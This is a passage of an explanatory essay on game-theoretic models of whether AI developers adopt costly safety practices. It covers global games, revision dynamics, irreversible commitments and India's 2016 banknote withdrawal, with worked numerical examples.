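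The argument depends on readings at which one choice is best whatever the others do, even if such readings hardly ever occur. Suppose everyone knew that s could never exceed 10, so that no developer would ever adopt alone. Elimination could then start only from the lowest readings. It would still rule out adoption below 5, but above 5 developers could either all adopt or all stay out. To predict that developers adopt when s = 6, we therefore have to assume they think it possible, however unlikely, that the practice leaves a developer better off even if it adopts alone. The prediction that they stay out when s = 4 requires only that the practice might be a net burden even if everyone adopts it.

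### Why the marginal developer considers every share equally likely

A developer whose reading is exactly at the cutoff expects its rivals to adopt if their readings are higher than its own, so the number it expects to adopt depends on how its reading ranks among all the readings. The developer can't tell its rank from its reading, because a reading of 5 could be a high reading of a low s or a low reading of a high s. With nine rivals, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so each number of adopting rivals from 0 to 9 has a probability of one tenth.

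For a large population, let y be the developer's reading, σ the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the true value is s, the share of rivals with higher readings is 1 - Φ((y - s)/σ), which is below z whenever s is below y + σΦ⁻¹(z). Given its reading, the developer believes that s is normally distributed around y with standard deviation σ, so the probability that the share is below z is Φ(Φ⁻¹(z)), which equals z. Since this holds for every z between 0 and 1, the developer believes that the share is uniformly distributed. This belief doesn't depend on σ, which is why the cutoff doesn't either. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) has the same belief in a formula for N players, which gives each number of adopters from 0 to N - 1 a weight of 1/N.

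Other developers don't hold the uniform belief. With errors of 1, a developer whose reading is 6 expects about 76 percent of its rivals to adopt, and so expects to gain 3.6 a year. Under the uniform belief it would expect to gain 1. Adopting is the better choice in both cases, and Morris and Shin prove that the two beliefs always lead to the same choice as long as a higher s makes adoption more attractive. Developers can therefore skip the rounds of reasoning and reach the same decisions by estimating s, assuming that every adoption share is equally likely, and choosing the better option on that assumption.

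### Public announcements

In practice developers also share some information about s. An insurer may publish its discounts for systems that outside experts have tested, or a court may rule on a developer's liability. Morris and Shin represent this as a public estimate of s that everyone sees, with its own error. Each developer combines it with its private reading, giving more weight to the more accurate of the two. Let σ be the standard deviation of the private errors and τ that of the public error, both divided by k. There is a single equilibrium, whatever the public estimate turns out to be, if

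(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

The right side is about 6.3. If the condition fails, there are several equilibria for some public estimates. In the units of the running example, with k = 10:

| Private error | Public error | Left side | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | one |
| 1 | 1 | 67 | several possible |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | one |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 | several possible |

In the last row, several equilibria are possible even though the public estimate is five times less accurate than each developer's private reading. When private readings are much more accurate than the public estimate, there is a single equilibrium roughly when σ is less than 3.5 times τ². If the public error is halved, private errors must therefore be about four times smaller to keep a single equilibrium.

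A public estimate has this effect because a developer can use it to infer where it ranks among its rivals. Suppose the public estimate is 7, and a developer's private reading is low enough to bring its combined estimate down to 5. The developer will conclude that most rivals have higher estimates. It then expects most of them to adopt, rather than thinking every adoption share equally likely, so it prefers to adopt as well. With a private error of 1 and a public error of 2, the cutoff falls from 5 to about 1.5. A public estimate of 3 raises the cutoff to about 8.5. A pessimistic announcement can therefore prevent adoption at s = 6, and an optimistic one can cause it at s = 4.

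If the public estimate is accurate enough, all the combined estimates lie close to it, and each developer knows this. With both errors at 1 and a public estimate of 5, there are three possible cutoffs: one just above 0, one at 5 and one just below 10. If developers expect the low cutoff, each is confident that nearly all its rivals' estimates are above it, and adopts. If they expect the high cutoff, each is confident that nearly all its rivals' estimates are below it, and stays out. Three equilibria remained in the earlier example for the same reason. Private benefits varied around an average of 6, but every developer knew that average exactly.

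Even when there is only one equilibrium, people react more strongly to public information than its accuracy would justify. Near the middle of the range, with errors of 1 and 2, Morris and Shin's formula implies that offsetting a change in the public estimate takes a change in the private reading about 15 times larger than it would if only information about s mattered. As indirect evidence, they cite Chwe's study of television advertising during the Super Bowl. Advertisers paid a premium for the huge audience when selling products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, but not when selling products like batteries.

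Developers could also tell each other their readings. Morris and Shin consider two players who talk before they choose whether to adopt. Honest talk can lead to the best outcome if a player who doesn't adopt gains nothing from the other's adoption. If such a player does gain, each will want to persuade the other to adopt whether or not it plans to adopt itself. Full honesty that leads to the best outcome is then no longer an equilibrium, though partly informative talk may still help. AI developers appear to be in the second situation, because a rival's precautions reduce the risk to everyone. A developer's public praise for a safety practice is then weak evidence that the developer will adopt it.

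It is hard to know whether the condition for a single equilibrium holds in any real industry. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists this difficulty among the criticisms of global games. Another criticism it lists is that public signals created by players' own choices, such as prices, can restore several equilibria. AI developers probably have accurate private information about their own customers and costs. But much of what they know about future regulation and liability comes from the same public sources.

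### Other small changes to beliefs

A more fundamental criticism is that private errors are only one way to introduce a little uncertainty, and other ways favour other outcomes. Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* with a game by Ariel Rubinstein whose numbers match the running example with s = 4. There are two developers, and s is -4 or 4 with equal probability. The first developer learns which. If s is 4, its computer automatically emails the second developer's computer, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost. When one does, the exchange stops and both developers choose.

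If s is -4, the first developer stays out. If the second developer has received nothing, it considers -4 twice as likely as 4, so it stays out as well. If the first developer knows that s is 4 but has had no confirmation, the chance that its own message was lost, rather than the reply, is two thirds. It therefore expects to lose at least 6.7 a year by adopting without its rival, against a private benefit of 4, so it stays out. The same reasoning applies after every further message. Two developers who have exchanged a hundred messages both know that s is 4, both know that the other knows, and so on for many more levels, but neither adopts.

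In a second version, 12 replaces the -4. If s is 12, the first developer adopts regardless of what the other does. A developer waiting for a confirmation now thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will adopt, so its expected loss is at most 3.3, which is less than 4. It therefore adopts, and so does every developer further along the chain. After a hundred messages, developers in the two versions have the same beliefs about s, about each other's beliefs about s, and so on for about a hundred levels, yet they make opposite choices.

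Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. They call a choice rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination described above. When a model with finitely many possible beliefs leaves a player with several rationalizable choices, a suitable small change to the player's beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable choice. Someone who can observe only a limited number of levels of belief therefore can't rule out any of these choices. For s = 4, this equally undermines the prediction of non-adoption from risk dominance and the prediction of adoption from payoff dominance.

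Defenders of global games can reply that private errors have an economic rationale, since companies learn about their markets from separate and imperfect sources. The version of the email game that leads to adoption needs a particular story in which s might well have been 12. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that the result changes if developers start from a shared understanding that s is almost certainly 4. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris study this case, in which a small change can select non-adoption but not adoption. According to Morris and Shin, in games with two choices and identical players, the risk-dominant outcome remains an equilibrium under every small change of this kind.

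Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers another assumption unnecessarily demanding in many settings. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem requires that players rule out almost nothing about the payoffs, so that each choice could conceivably be best regardless of what others do. But if all developers know that no one would adopt a costly pause alone, for instance, the version of the email game with s = 12 cannot arise.

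These replies make the private-error model a reasonable default when developers learn about s mainly from their own business. They are less convincing against another of Weinstein and Yildiz's examples, taken from Morris and Shin. That example uses only an accurate public estimate and accurate private readings, and the public estimate determines which outcome is selected. Such shared news is at least as realistic as private errors, so predicting whether developers will adopt the practice requires knowing what they have all heard as well as the size of s.

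### Developers that differ in cost or size

The product test and van Damme and Carlsson's result also apply when two developers differ. Suppose an established laboratory has s = 8 because its business customers insist on testing, while a start-up has s = 3. With k = 10 for both, the products are 8 × 3 = 24 for adoption and 2 × 7 = 14 for non-adoption. Adoption is therefore risk-dominant, even though the start-up would not adopt if it thought its rival equally likely to adopt or not. In general, adoption is risk-dominant if the two tipping shares, here 0.2 and 0.7, add up to less than 1.

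Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2001), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the analysis to any number of different players with any number of choices. They prove that still only one outcome remains as the private errors shrink. But which one remains may depend on fine details of the errors, such as their distribution, which nobody is likely to know for a real industry.

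They also give conditions under which the details don't matter. These build on the idea of a potential, a single function that changes by exactly a player's own gain whenever that player switches. The running example has one even if s varies among developers. If m of N developers adopt, its value is

(sum of the adopters' s) - km + km(m - 1)/(2(N - 1))

The selected outcome is the set of adopters that makes the potential largest. The potential is 0 if nobody adopts and N times (average s - k/2) if everyone does. With ten developers, five with s = 8 and five with s = 3, the potential is 5 if all adopt and about 1.1 if only the first five do, so everyone adopts. Developers with little to gain join because they expect the others to. If the two groups instead have s = 9 and s = 0.5, the potential is -2.5 if all adopt and about 6.1 if only the first group does, so only the first group adopts.

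When some players are larger than others, the details of the errors in their information can affect the outcome. Morris and Shin describe a model of currency crises, developed with Corsetti and Dasgupta, in which one large speculator and many small ones decide whether to attack a currency. The outcome depends on how well informed the large speculator is compared with the small ones. A leading AI laboratory may have similar influence if a practice succeeds only once a critical share of the industry adopts it.

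Developers may also choose among several levels of a practice, such as no evaluation, internal evaluation and outside evaluation. Frankel and colleagues' result applies here if developers are all uncertain only about a single quantity that makes higher levels more attractive to everyone. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, studies two players who instead receive noisy information about the whole table of payoffs. A single outcome still survives in almost all such games when each player has two choices, but with more than two, the payoffs must satisfy a further condition.

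## Developers who look ahead and can revise their choice only occasionally

In a global game, all developers choose once, at the same moment. A real developer can revise its choice, but it may review its safety policy only about once a year and keep its decision until the next review, while rivals review theirs on other dates. A developer that looks ahead therefore cares how many rivals will adopt a safety practice before its next review, as well as how many already have. If it expects enough of them to follow, it may adopt the practice even if doing so loses money at first.

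*An Approach to Equilibrium Selection* (Matsui and Matsuyama, 1995) studies this situation in a very large population of anonymous players who meet at random to play a game with two choices. The players are rational and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. Each player can revise their choice only at random times, which are independent of other players' and come q times a year on average. When q = 1, the average wait is a year, but some developers wait a month and others three years.

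A developer with a chance to revise compares its payoffs only up to its next chance. It can then choose afresh whatever it chose before, so everything after that date is the same either way. Matsui and Matsuyama define two kinds of stability in terms of perfect-foresight paths, which are self-confirming paths of the adoption share like those in the mean-field loop:

- An outcome is absorbing if every perfect-foresight path that starts close enough to it leads to it.
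- An outcome is globally accessible if, from every starting share, at least one perfect-foresight path leads to it.

### When developers can escape from non-adoption

Suppose that nobody has adopted the practice, and that developers come to expect everyone to adopt at the first chance. After t years, a fraction exp(-qt) of them have not yet had a chance, so the adoption share is

x(t) = 1 - exp(-qt)

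With q = 1, this is 39 percent after six months and 63 percent after a year.

A developer that adopts at the very start gains s - k exp(-qt) a year at time t. This counts only if it has not had another chance by then, which has probability exp(-qt), and the developer also discounts it by exp(-rt). Adding up over time gives

∫ exp(-(r + q)t) [s - k exp(-qt)] dt = s/(r + q) - k/(r + 2q)

The total is at least zero when

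x* ≤ q/(r + 2q)

The right side is the average adoption share that the developer will face before its next chance to revise its choice, with later moments discounted. Adopting first is worthwhile if this average is at least the tipping share. Developers whose chances come later face higher shares, so they want to adopt too, and the expectation comes true.

Full adoption can unravel in the same way. If everyone has adopted and expects everyone to leave at the first chance, the share after t years is exp(-qt). Its discounted average is (r + q)/(r + 2q), and leaving pays when

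x* ≥ (r + q)/(r + 2q)

With a discount rate of r = 0.1 and q = 1, the two bounds are 0.476 and 0.524. When s = 6, the tipping share of 0.4 is below the lower bound, so developers can escape from non-adoption. The first to adopt loses 4 a year at first, starts to gain after about six months, and can expect a total net gain of 0.7 before it can next revise its choice. When s = 4, the first adopter would expect to lose 1.1 even if everyone followed as fast as possible. The tipping share is then 0.6, which is above the upper bound, so full adoption can unravel.

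The same calculation for other starting shares shows where the adoption share can go:

| Share at the start | s = 6 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | can rise to 1 or end at 0 | ends at 0 |
| 0.24 to 0.76 | can rise to 1 or fall to 0 | can rise to 1 or fall to 0 |
| Above 0.76 | ends at 1 | can end at 1 or fall to 0 |

Full adoption is therefore both absorbing and globally accessible when s = 6, and non-adoption is neither. When s = 4, the reverse is true.

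Developers can escape non-adoption when s = 6, but they won't necessarily do so. If they expect the share to stay at zero, one that adopts will lose 4 a year until its next chance to revise, or about 3.6 in total after discounting. Nobody adopts, so that expectation also comes true. The model doesn't explain what would make developers switch from one expectation to the other. In the model, a change of expectations could end non-adoption when s = 6, but it couldn't undo full adoption.

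### Why frequent revision leads back to risk dominance

The bounds depend only on how large the discount rate is compared with the revision rate. With r = 0.1, they are:

| Revision rate (q) | Escape from non-adoption possible if x* is at most | Full adoption can unravel if x* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| 12 | 0.498 | 0.502 |

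Both bounds approach one half as chances to revise become more frequent. If the tipping share is below one half, which is the condition for risk dominance, then in the limit adoption is the only absorbing outcome and is globally accessible. Matsui and Matsuyama prove this for two-player games with two choices and two strict equilibria, where each player would lose by changing alone.

The limit is one half because a developer doesn't know how early it will get to revise relative to the others. All developers are equally likely to get the next chance, so when a developer's chance comes, the share that has already switched is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The developer at the cutoff in a global game holds the same uniform belief.

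When developers can revise their choice less often, the result depends on how patient they are. With s = 6, escape is possible only if the discount rate is at most half the revision rate. A developer that can revise once a year would have to value a gain a year from now at least 61 percent as much as the same gain today. Most companies would meet that condition in ordinary times, but a developer that expects the race to be decided within a year or two might not. If developers can revise only once in ten years, even a discount rate of 10 percent is too high.

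The selection result extends to some games with more than two choices, such as a choice among several levels of evaluation. Hofbauer and Sorger analyse symmetric two-player games that have a potential, as the running example does. They show that when players are patient enough, the outcome with the largest potential is the only one that is both absorbing and globally accessible. However, foresight doesn't always lead to a single outcome in coordination games. *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics* includes a three-player game requiring unanimity in which several outcomes are globally accessible even with little friction.

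### Payoffs that drift at random

*Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) shows that random changes in payoffs can leave only one possible path. In the model, workers choose between a sector with constant productivity and a manufacturing sector that becomes more productive as more people join it. If outside conditions such as the price of oil stay fixed, there is a range in which either sector can grow because workers expect it to. Frankel and Pauzner then let conditions follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random movement whose past changes don't help predict future ones.

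Suppose that the private benefit s in the running example drifts in this way with no average trend, that it now stands just below 10, and that nobody has adopted the practice. If s were fixed, a lone adopter would make a small loss, and everyone could stay out forever. But a drifting s will probably spend some time above 10 before a developer's next chance to revise its choice, and developers who choose during that time will adopt regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. A developer choosing now therefore expects some others to adopt too, so it adopts at once. Its rivals can work this out, so adopting is also the best choice at a slightly lower s and, by the same reasoning, at a lower one still. A matching argument against adoption starts from values of s so low that nobody would adopt even if everyone else did, and works upwards.

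Frankel and Pauzner show that the two arguments meet by first drawing a line where the argument from above stops. For each adoption share, the line gives the value of s above which developers must adopt. They then slide a copy of this line up from low values of s until the argument against adoption also stops. At some point on the copy, a developer is indifferent between adopting and staying out. A developer at the same adoption share on the original line is also indifferent. Both expect the same random changes in s and, because the lines have the same shape, the same future adoption shares. If the lines were apart, the developer on the original line would have a higher s at every moment and would strictly prefer to adopt. The lines must therefore coincide, so the current values of s and x determine what every developer does.

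This holds for shocks of any size, however small. Rumours and changes of mood that don't affect payoffs can no longer change the outcome.

Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, calculate the dividing line for very slow drift. In the terms of the running example, developers adopt when

x* < (q + rx)/(r + 2q)

and otherwise stay out or leave. The right side equals the lower of the two earlier bounds when nobody has adopted and the upper one when everyone has. With r = 0.1 and q = 1, developers now adopt at s = 6 and abandon the practice at s = 4 whatever the current share. The escape that was merely possible with a fixed s = 6 is the only outcome once s drifts. The current share matters only when s is between about 4.8 and 5.2.

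The formula comes from what happens on the dividing line, where a small random movement in s sends the population one way or the other. If it goes up, the non-adopters join, and the share rises at a rate of q(1 - x). If it goes down, the adopters leave, and the share falls at a rate of qx. Burdzy and colleagues prove that the chance of going up is proportional to the speed of the rise, which makes it 1 - x. A patient developer expects half of the rival choices it will face before its next chance to be ones already in force, and a fraction x of those are to adopt. The other half will be new choices, which are to adopt with probability 1 - x. The average is

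½x + ½(1 - x) = ½

so the current share cancels out. Impatient developers give more weight to the choices already in force, because they face those first. History then matters more:

| | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 6 | adopt at any share | adopt if the share is above 0.2 |
| s = 4 | leave at any share | adopt only if the share is above 0.8 |

In the right-hand column, with s = 4 and 70 percent adoption, an adopter currently gains 1 a year, but it still drops the practice at its first chance because it expects the others to drop it too.

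As chances to revise become very frequent, every developer adopts when s is above 5 and drops the practice when s is below 5. Developers switch almost as soon as s crosses that value, so a long record of full adoption does not protect the practice against a fall in the private benefit. In models of trial and error, by contrast, developers may take extremely long to reach the selected outcome. Frankel and Pauzner also show that when the effect of the adoption share is nonlinear, the cutoff depends on the average payoff over all shares, each counted equally. This supports the version of risk dominance based on the uniform belief rather than the one based on exactly half adopting.

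### What the single path requires

As in a global game, each choice must have some chance of becoming best regardless of what others do, though here that may be decades away. Burdzy and colleagues prove a weaker result for when only one of the two extremes is possible. If s could one day exceed 10 but could never fall below 0, developers with frequent chances to revise would still have to adopt whenever s is above 5. Below 5, the argument would not determine whether they adopt. A credible prospect of laws or insurance terms that would make the practice worthwhile for a lone adopter could therefore help long before anyone enacts them.

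The result also requires payoffs to change often and the changes to last for a while. If s moved only when a court ruled or a legislature acted, developers just below the dividing line might all leave before the next change, and the share could fall too far for that change to reverse the decline. The result still holds with occasional jumps if s also makes small continuous movements. Frankel and Burdzy's *Shocks and Business Cycles* extends the result to payoffs that tend to return to a normal level.

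The most doubtful assumption, which Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge, is that players make complicated calculations, trust others to make them too, and agree on fine details such as how the shocks behave. AI developers disagree publicly about how fast the technology will advance, so they are unlikely to share one model of how the benefits of a safety practice will change over the coming years. The reasoning is most convincing when s is far from 5, because it then requires fewer rounds.

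News can also change which outcome is selected. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) adds a policymaker who controls public information about payoffs and wants as many players as possible to choose one action. The policymaker stays silent unless the share choosing that action falls too far below a target. It then releases a public signal that will very probably make players slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. Repeated signals would probably raise players' confidence until the preferred action is best for them whatever others do. Players who foresee this have no reason to abandon the action in the first place.

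In the running example, such a policy could sustain adoption at s = 4, even though risk dominance favours non-adoption. The policy requires developers to think it possible that the practice would be worthwhile for a lone adopter. It also requires someone who knows more than the developers about whether it would be, and an AI regulator might not.

### A field test: India's banknote withdrawal

On 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that the 500 and 1,000 rupee notes, which made up 86.4 percent of the value of currency in circulation, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People could deposit old notes at banks, but the banks did not have enough new ones to hand out. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November, and supplies were largely back to normal by February. *Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) uses this episode to test what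 a large, temporary shock does when adoption by some makes adoption more attractive to others.

The data on retailers came from India's largest provider of mobile wallets, which let customers pay from a bank account by phone. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small and medium-sized merchants paid no fees. In the first week, transactions rose by more than 150 percent in number and almost 200 percent in value. Over the first month, activity roughly doubled each week. Growth slowed in January and use dipped briefly in February, but it did not fall back when cash returned.

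National figures can't separate the effects of the cash shortage from those of everything else that happened at the time. A district's reliance on chest banks, the local branches that distribute new notes, affected how badly it ran short, so Crouzet and colleagues compared districts that relied on them to different degrees. Districts with worse shortages had a larger and more lasting increase in the number of retailers using the wallet. More retailers also continued to join there each month after the government lifted the limits on withdrawals. Set-up costs alone could explain why existing users stayed, but would not normally cause new ones to keep joining.

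The third test examined the model's prediction that a temporary shock has a longer effect where more firms have already adopted. The model builds on the work of Frankel, Pauzner and Burdzy. Crouzet and colleagues compared districts by their distance to cities where the wallet was already common before the withdrawal. They did not compare districts by their own earlier adoption, because whatever made a district's retailers adopt early might also make them respond strongly later. Districts closer to these cities responded more strongly, both immediately and in the long run. Distance did not predict the take-up of mobile phones or online loans, so the closer districts were probably not just keener on technology in general.

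The running example with impatient developers shows how a small difference in initial adoption can decide the result. Let r = 1, q = 1 and s = 6, so that adoption continues by itself only above 20 percent. Suppose that a scandal unexpectedly raises s above 10 for two months, and that s then unexpectedly drops back to 6. If nobody had adopted before the scandal, adoption reaches 15 percent and falls back to zero. If 10 percent had adopted, it reaches 24 percent and keeps rising towards full adoption.

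Crouzet and colleagues measured how much one retailer's adoption influences another's by estimating their model from the difference between adoption rates soon after the shock and later. They calculate that without this influence, the medium-run response would have been 45 percent lower and adoption would have been declining. They also simulated a cash shortage that was about half as severe at first but had twice the half-life and the same total size in present value. Long-run adoption would have been about 20 percent higher, with smaller differences between regions, because places with few early users would have had more time to reach the point where adoption continues by itself.

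These results are good evidence that history matters, because districts that went through the same national event ended up with different levels of adoption, in the direction their starting points predicted. If beliefs alone had determined whether adoption was high or low, proximity to existing users would have had no particular reason to matter so much. Expectations still played a part, since a retailer's decision depended on how long it thought the shortage would last. The 45 percent figure depends on a model with a single equilibrium, so it can't show whether Indian retailers could also have followed another path. The sudden announcement on national television might have changed what retailers expected of each other as well as their need for the wallet.

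The study supports the idea that a temporary push can permanently change what AI developers do if it lasts long enough and some developers have already adopted the practice. But joining the wallet cost retailers almost nothing, and those who joined early did not lose business to competitors while they waited for others. An AI developer that adopts a costly practice first takes a loss, so it would need more confidence that its rivals will follow.

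## Commitments that cannot be reversed

An irreversible commitment is one that a developer cannot withdraw, or can withdraw only by accepting prohibitive losses. A developer that adopts a safety practice first can make its rivals more likely to follow by committing to the practice irreversibly. It might publish its evaluation tools, sign a long contract with outside evaluators, or write the practice into a corporate charter that it cannot amend.

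Irreversible commitments reassure developers who choose later, because the share of developers that have adopted the practice can rise but never fall. They also make each developer want to wait until the early losses are over, because a developer that commits too early can't limit its losses by leaving. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how many developers there are and how quickly they can respond to each other.

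### Three developers in a fixed order

Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C, with s = 4 and k = 10. An adopter's yearly payoff is -6 if it is alone, -1 if one other developer has adopted and 4 if both others have. A decides in the first year, B in the second and C in the third. Each sees the earlier choices, and adoption is permanent. The yearly discount factor, d, is the value today of 1 received a year from now.

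Backward induction solves such a game by starting with the last decision. If A and B have adopted, C gains 4 a year by adopting, so it adopts. B can work this out. If A has adopted, B loses 1 in its first year and gains 4 a year after that, which is worth 35 when d = 0.9 and 8.3 when d = 0.7, so B adopts too. A therefore knows that going first will bring in both of the others, and that it will receive

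-6 - d + 4d²/(1 - d)

This is 25.5 when d = 0.9 and -0.2 when d = 0.7, and it changes sign at about d = 0.704. If A declines, at most two developers can ever adopt, and each would lose at least 1 a year by doing so, so nobody adopts.

So patient developers all adopt at s = 4, even though risk dominance favours non-adoption. No one has to be optimistic about the others, because B and C follow out of self-interest. Irreversibility matters most for B, which never loses more than 1 because A can't drop the practice. If A could, B might end up alone and lose 6 a year.

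These figures leave out the shared risk, which matters to A because its choice determines whether all three developers adopt the practice or none do. If universal adoption lowers the risk by an amount worth 20 a year to each developer, as in the earlier example, A's total at d = 0.7 rises from -0.2 to about 48.

The second effect of irreversibility is not visible when the order is fixed. The table shows the value of each place in the order, counted from the first year.

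| Place in the order | Gain in year 1, in year 2 and in each later year | Total when d = 0.9 | Total when d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | -6, -1, 4 | 25.5 | -0.2 |
| Second | 0, -1, 4 | 31.5 | 5.8 |
| Third | 0, 0, 4 | 32.4 | 6.5 |

All three would like to go last. If they can choose when to move, each may wait, hoping another will start.

### Gale's theorem on choosing when to move

*Dynamic coordination games* (Gale, 1995) studies this problem for any number of players. Each player can make one investment of fixed size, at any date, and can never undo it. An investor pays a cost once and then receives revenue that increases with the share of players who have invested. The investment is profitable if everyone makes it and unprofitable for a player who remains the only investor. A player who never invests receives nothing. Players discount the future, know each other's payoffs and see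 all earlier moves. The running example with s = 4 fits this description if revenue is 10x a year and the cost, spread over the years, is 6 a year.

Gale looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every player's plan is a best reply from any point the game could reach, so no one relies on an empty threat. He proves that with a fixed number of players and short enough periods between moves, all players almost certainly invest almost at once in every such equilibrium. Under these conditions, it is no longer an equilibrium for nobody to invest, as it is when all players choose once and simultaneously.

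The proof extends the reasoning of A, B and C. Once enough players have invested, the rest gain by investing immediately. When the number of investors is one short of that threshold, each remaining player knows that its own investment will bring in everyone else a period later. Gale applies the same argument to each earlier investment, back to the first. A long wait is impossible at any stage, because any player could end it by investing, bear a loss for a few short periods and collect the full benefit much sooner.

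Suppose the three developers can act once a year and d = 0.9. In one equilibrium, they all wait six years and then adopt together. A developer that adopted at once would lose 6 in each of the first two years, because its rivals would wait one more year for each other. After that, it would gain 4 a year. Adopting at once is therefore worth 21.0 to the developer, slightly less than the 21.3 it gets by waiting. If the developers can act once a month, the longest delay of this kind is five months.

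More players make delay worse. For a given period length, Gale constructs an equilibrium in which everyone invests only in period n*, where n* is the smallest whole number above the tipping share times the number of players. When s = 4, thirty developers can all wait until period 19, and three hundred can wait until period 181. With enough players, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests. If developers move yearly and d = 0.9, eight are enough. The first to adopt would expect the other seven to wait until the sixth year, and losing 6 a year for five years would slightly outweigh all its later gains. If developers move monthly, this equilibrium requires about a hundred of them.

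In Gale's model, investment succeeds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium only when players can react quickly relative to their number. Koh and colleagues leave out this condition when they summarize Gale's main result. The few leading AI laboratories come closer to meeting it than the industry as a whole does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a similar backward induction for firms that irreversibly stop advancing a dangerous technology.

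A laboratory's reaction time is harder to determine than it seems. Gale assumes that it equals the time needed to complete an investment, though he considers this unrealistic. He also points out that when players can't observe each other's investments directly, they have a reason to claim falsely that they have invested, to encourage the others. Rivals may then wait for physical proof, which has the same effect as a slower reaction. An AI company can read a competitor's announcement within minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether the competitor has handed its models to outside evaluators.

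The result also depends on when the payoffs begin. Gale shows that all delay disappears if an investment starts to earn only in the next period and those earnings reflect what others have invested by then. Under these conditions, a player gains nothing by waiting. A tax that took away an investor's first-period revenue would therefore speed up investment. Developers could structure a safety agreement similarly by signing it now and starting the practice a year later, when their rivals have had time to sign.

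Quick reactions are less helpful when developers wait in order to learn. In Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay* (1994), a player's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, but the others' actions reveal what they privately know about whether investing is worthwhile. When the time between decisions is very short, the game ends quickly in a form of herding, and investment collapses. If developers hesitate because they doubt a practice works, rather than because they fear adopting it alone, faster responses could lead them all to abandon it after a few early refusals.

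### Developers too small to be noticed

Gale's induction requires each player to know that others will respond to its investment. In a very large population, one developer's adoption doesn't visibly change the share of developers who have adopted, so it prompts no one else to adopt. Gale finds that with a continuum of infinitely small players, it is an equilibrium for nobody ever to invest, however short the periods are.

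Gale also tests whether rapid investment by a large but finite number of players survives a little noise. Players see only how many have invested, and each attempt to invest fails with a small probability. The benefits of others' investment arrive one period late, which puts the first investors at a disadvantage. Gale considers only equilibria in which no player is worse off when more players have already invested. At any given point in such a game, nobody invests if the number of players is large enough. Without noise, a group just large enough to tip the population can start together because each member believes that the attempt depends on them, but no one can believe that when there are thousands of players and some attempts fail at random.

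The model of occasional revision from Matsui and Matsuyama shows how much of the difficulty comes from the option to wait. Make adoption permanent, and suppose again that developers expect everyone to adopt at the first chance, so that the share rises from zero to 1 - exp(-qt) after t years. A developer that passes up its first chance can still adopt at its next one. Its choice therefore affects only the time between the two chances, and adoption can start under the same condition as when choices were reversible:

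x* ≤ q/(r + 2q)

With r = 0.1 and q = 1, the bound is 0.476, so s has to be at least 5.2.

Now suppose that each developer gets only one chance, and that it is now or never. Adopting at the very start is worth

∫ exp(-rt) [s - k exp(-qt)] dt = s/r - k/(r + q)

This is at least zero when

x* ≤ q/(r + q)

The bound is now 0.909, and any s above 0.91 is enough.

Adopting the practice has the same payoffs in both cases, but the alternative to adopting differs. When s = 4, adopting at the start is worth 30.9 to a developer if everyone else adopts at the first chance. In the now-or-never case, the alternative is worth 0, so the developer adopts. If it can wait for its next chance, others bear the worst of the early losses and it can expect 32.0. Every developer therefore waits, nobody goes first, and they all end up with 0. Removing the option to wait makes everyone better off because developers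 can no longer leave the early losses to others.

A deadline could have this effect, for instance if a group of developers offered membership in a joint evaluation scheme only once. But developers have to believe that the offer won't be repeated. Members lose business to every developer that stays out, so they have a strong reason to admit latecomers, and a developer that foresees this will wait. Even under the now-or-never condition, adoption can start but isn't guaranteed to, because a developer that expects no one else to use their single chance will still decline.

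Irreversibility helps a large population more once some developers have adopted. When s = 4, even full adoption could unravel if developers can reverse their choices. If adoption is permanent, the share of adopters can't fall, and once it passes 60 percent, every remaining developer gains by adopting at its next chance, whatever it expects the others to do. Between 24 and 60 percent, the share can either rise to 100 percent or stay the same. Below 24 percent, it doesn't change.

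### Sequential adoption and the installed base

Economists studied similar problems in the 1980s because buyers and firms were choosing between incompatible technical standards. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, ask whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. They find that this can't happen if firms have identical preferences and complete information. But if firms don't know how much the others want to change, an industry may keep the old standard even though a better one is available, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

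Such uncertainty makes an irreversible commitment riskier for the first mover. Suppose that d = 0.9 and A does not know whether B and C value the practice enough to follow. If they do, A gets 25.5. If they don't, A loses 6 a year forever, which amounts to 60. A must therefore be at least 70 percent sure that both will follow. If A could drop the practice at the end of the second year after seeing B decline, it would lose only 11.4, and 31 percent would be enough. However, B might be less willing to follow a developer that could still leave.

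*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines an industry with an installed base of users committed to the existing technology. When users can only switch gradually, early adopters of the new standard bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility, which can again produce excess inertia.

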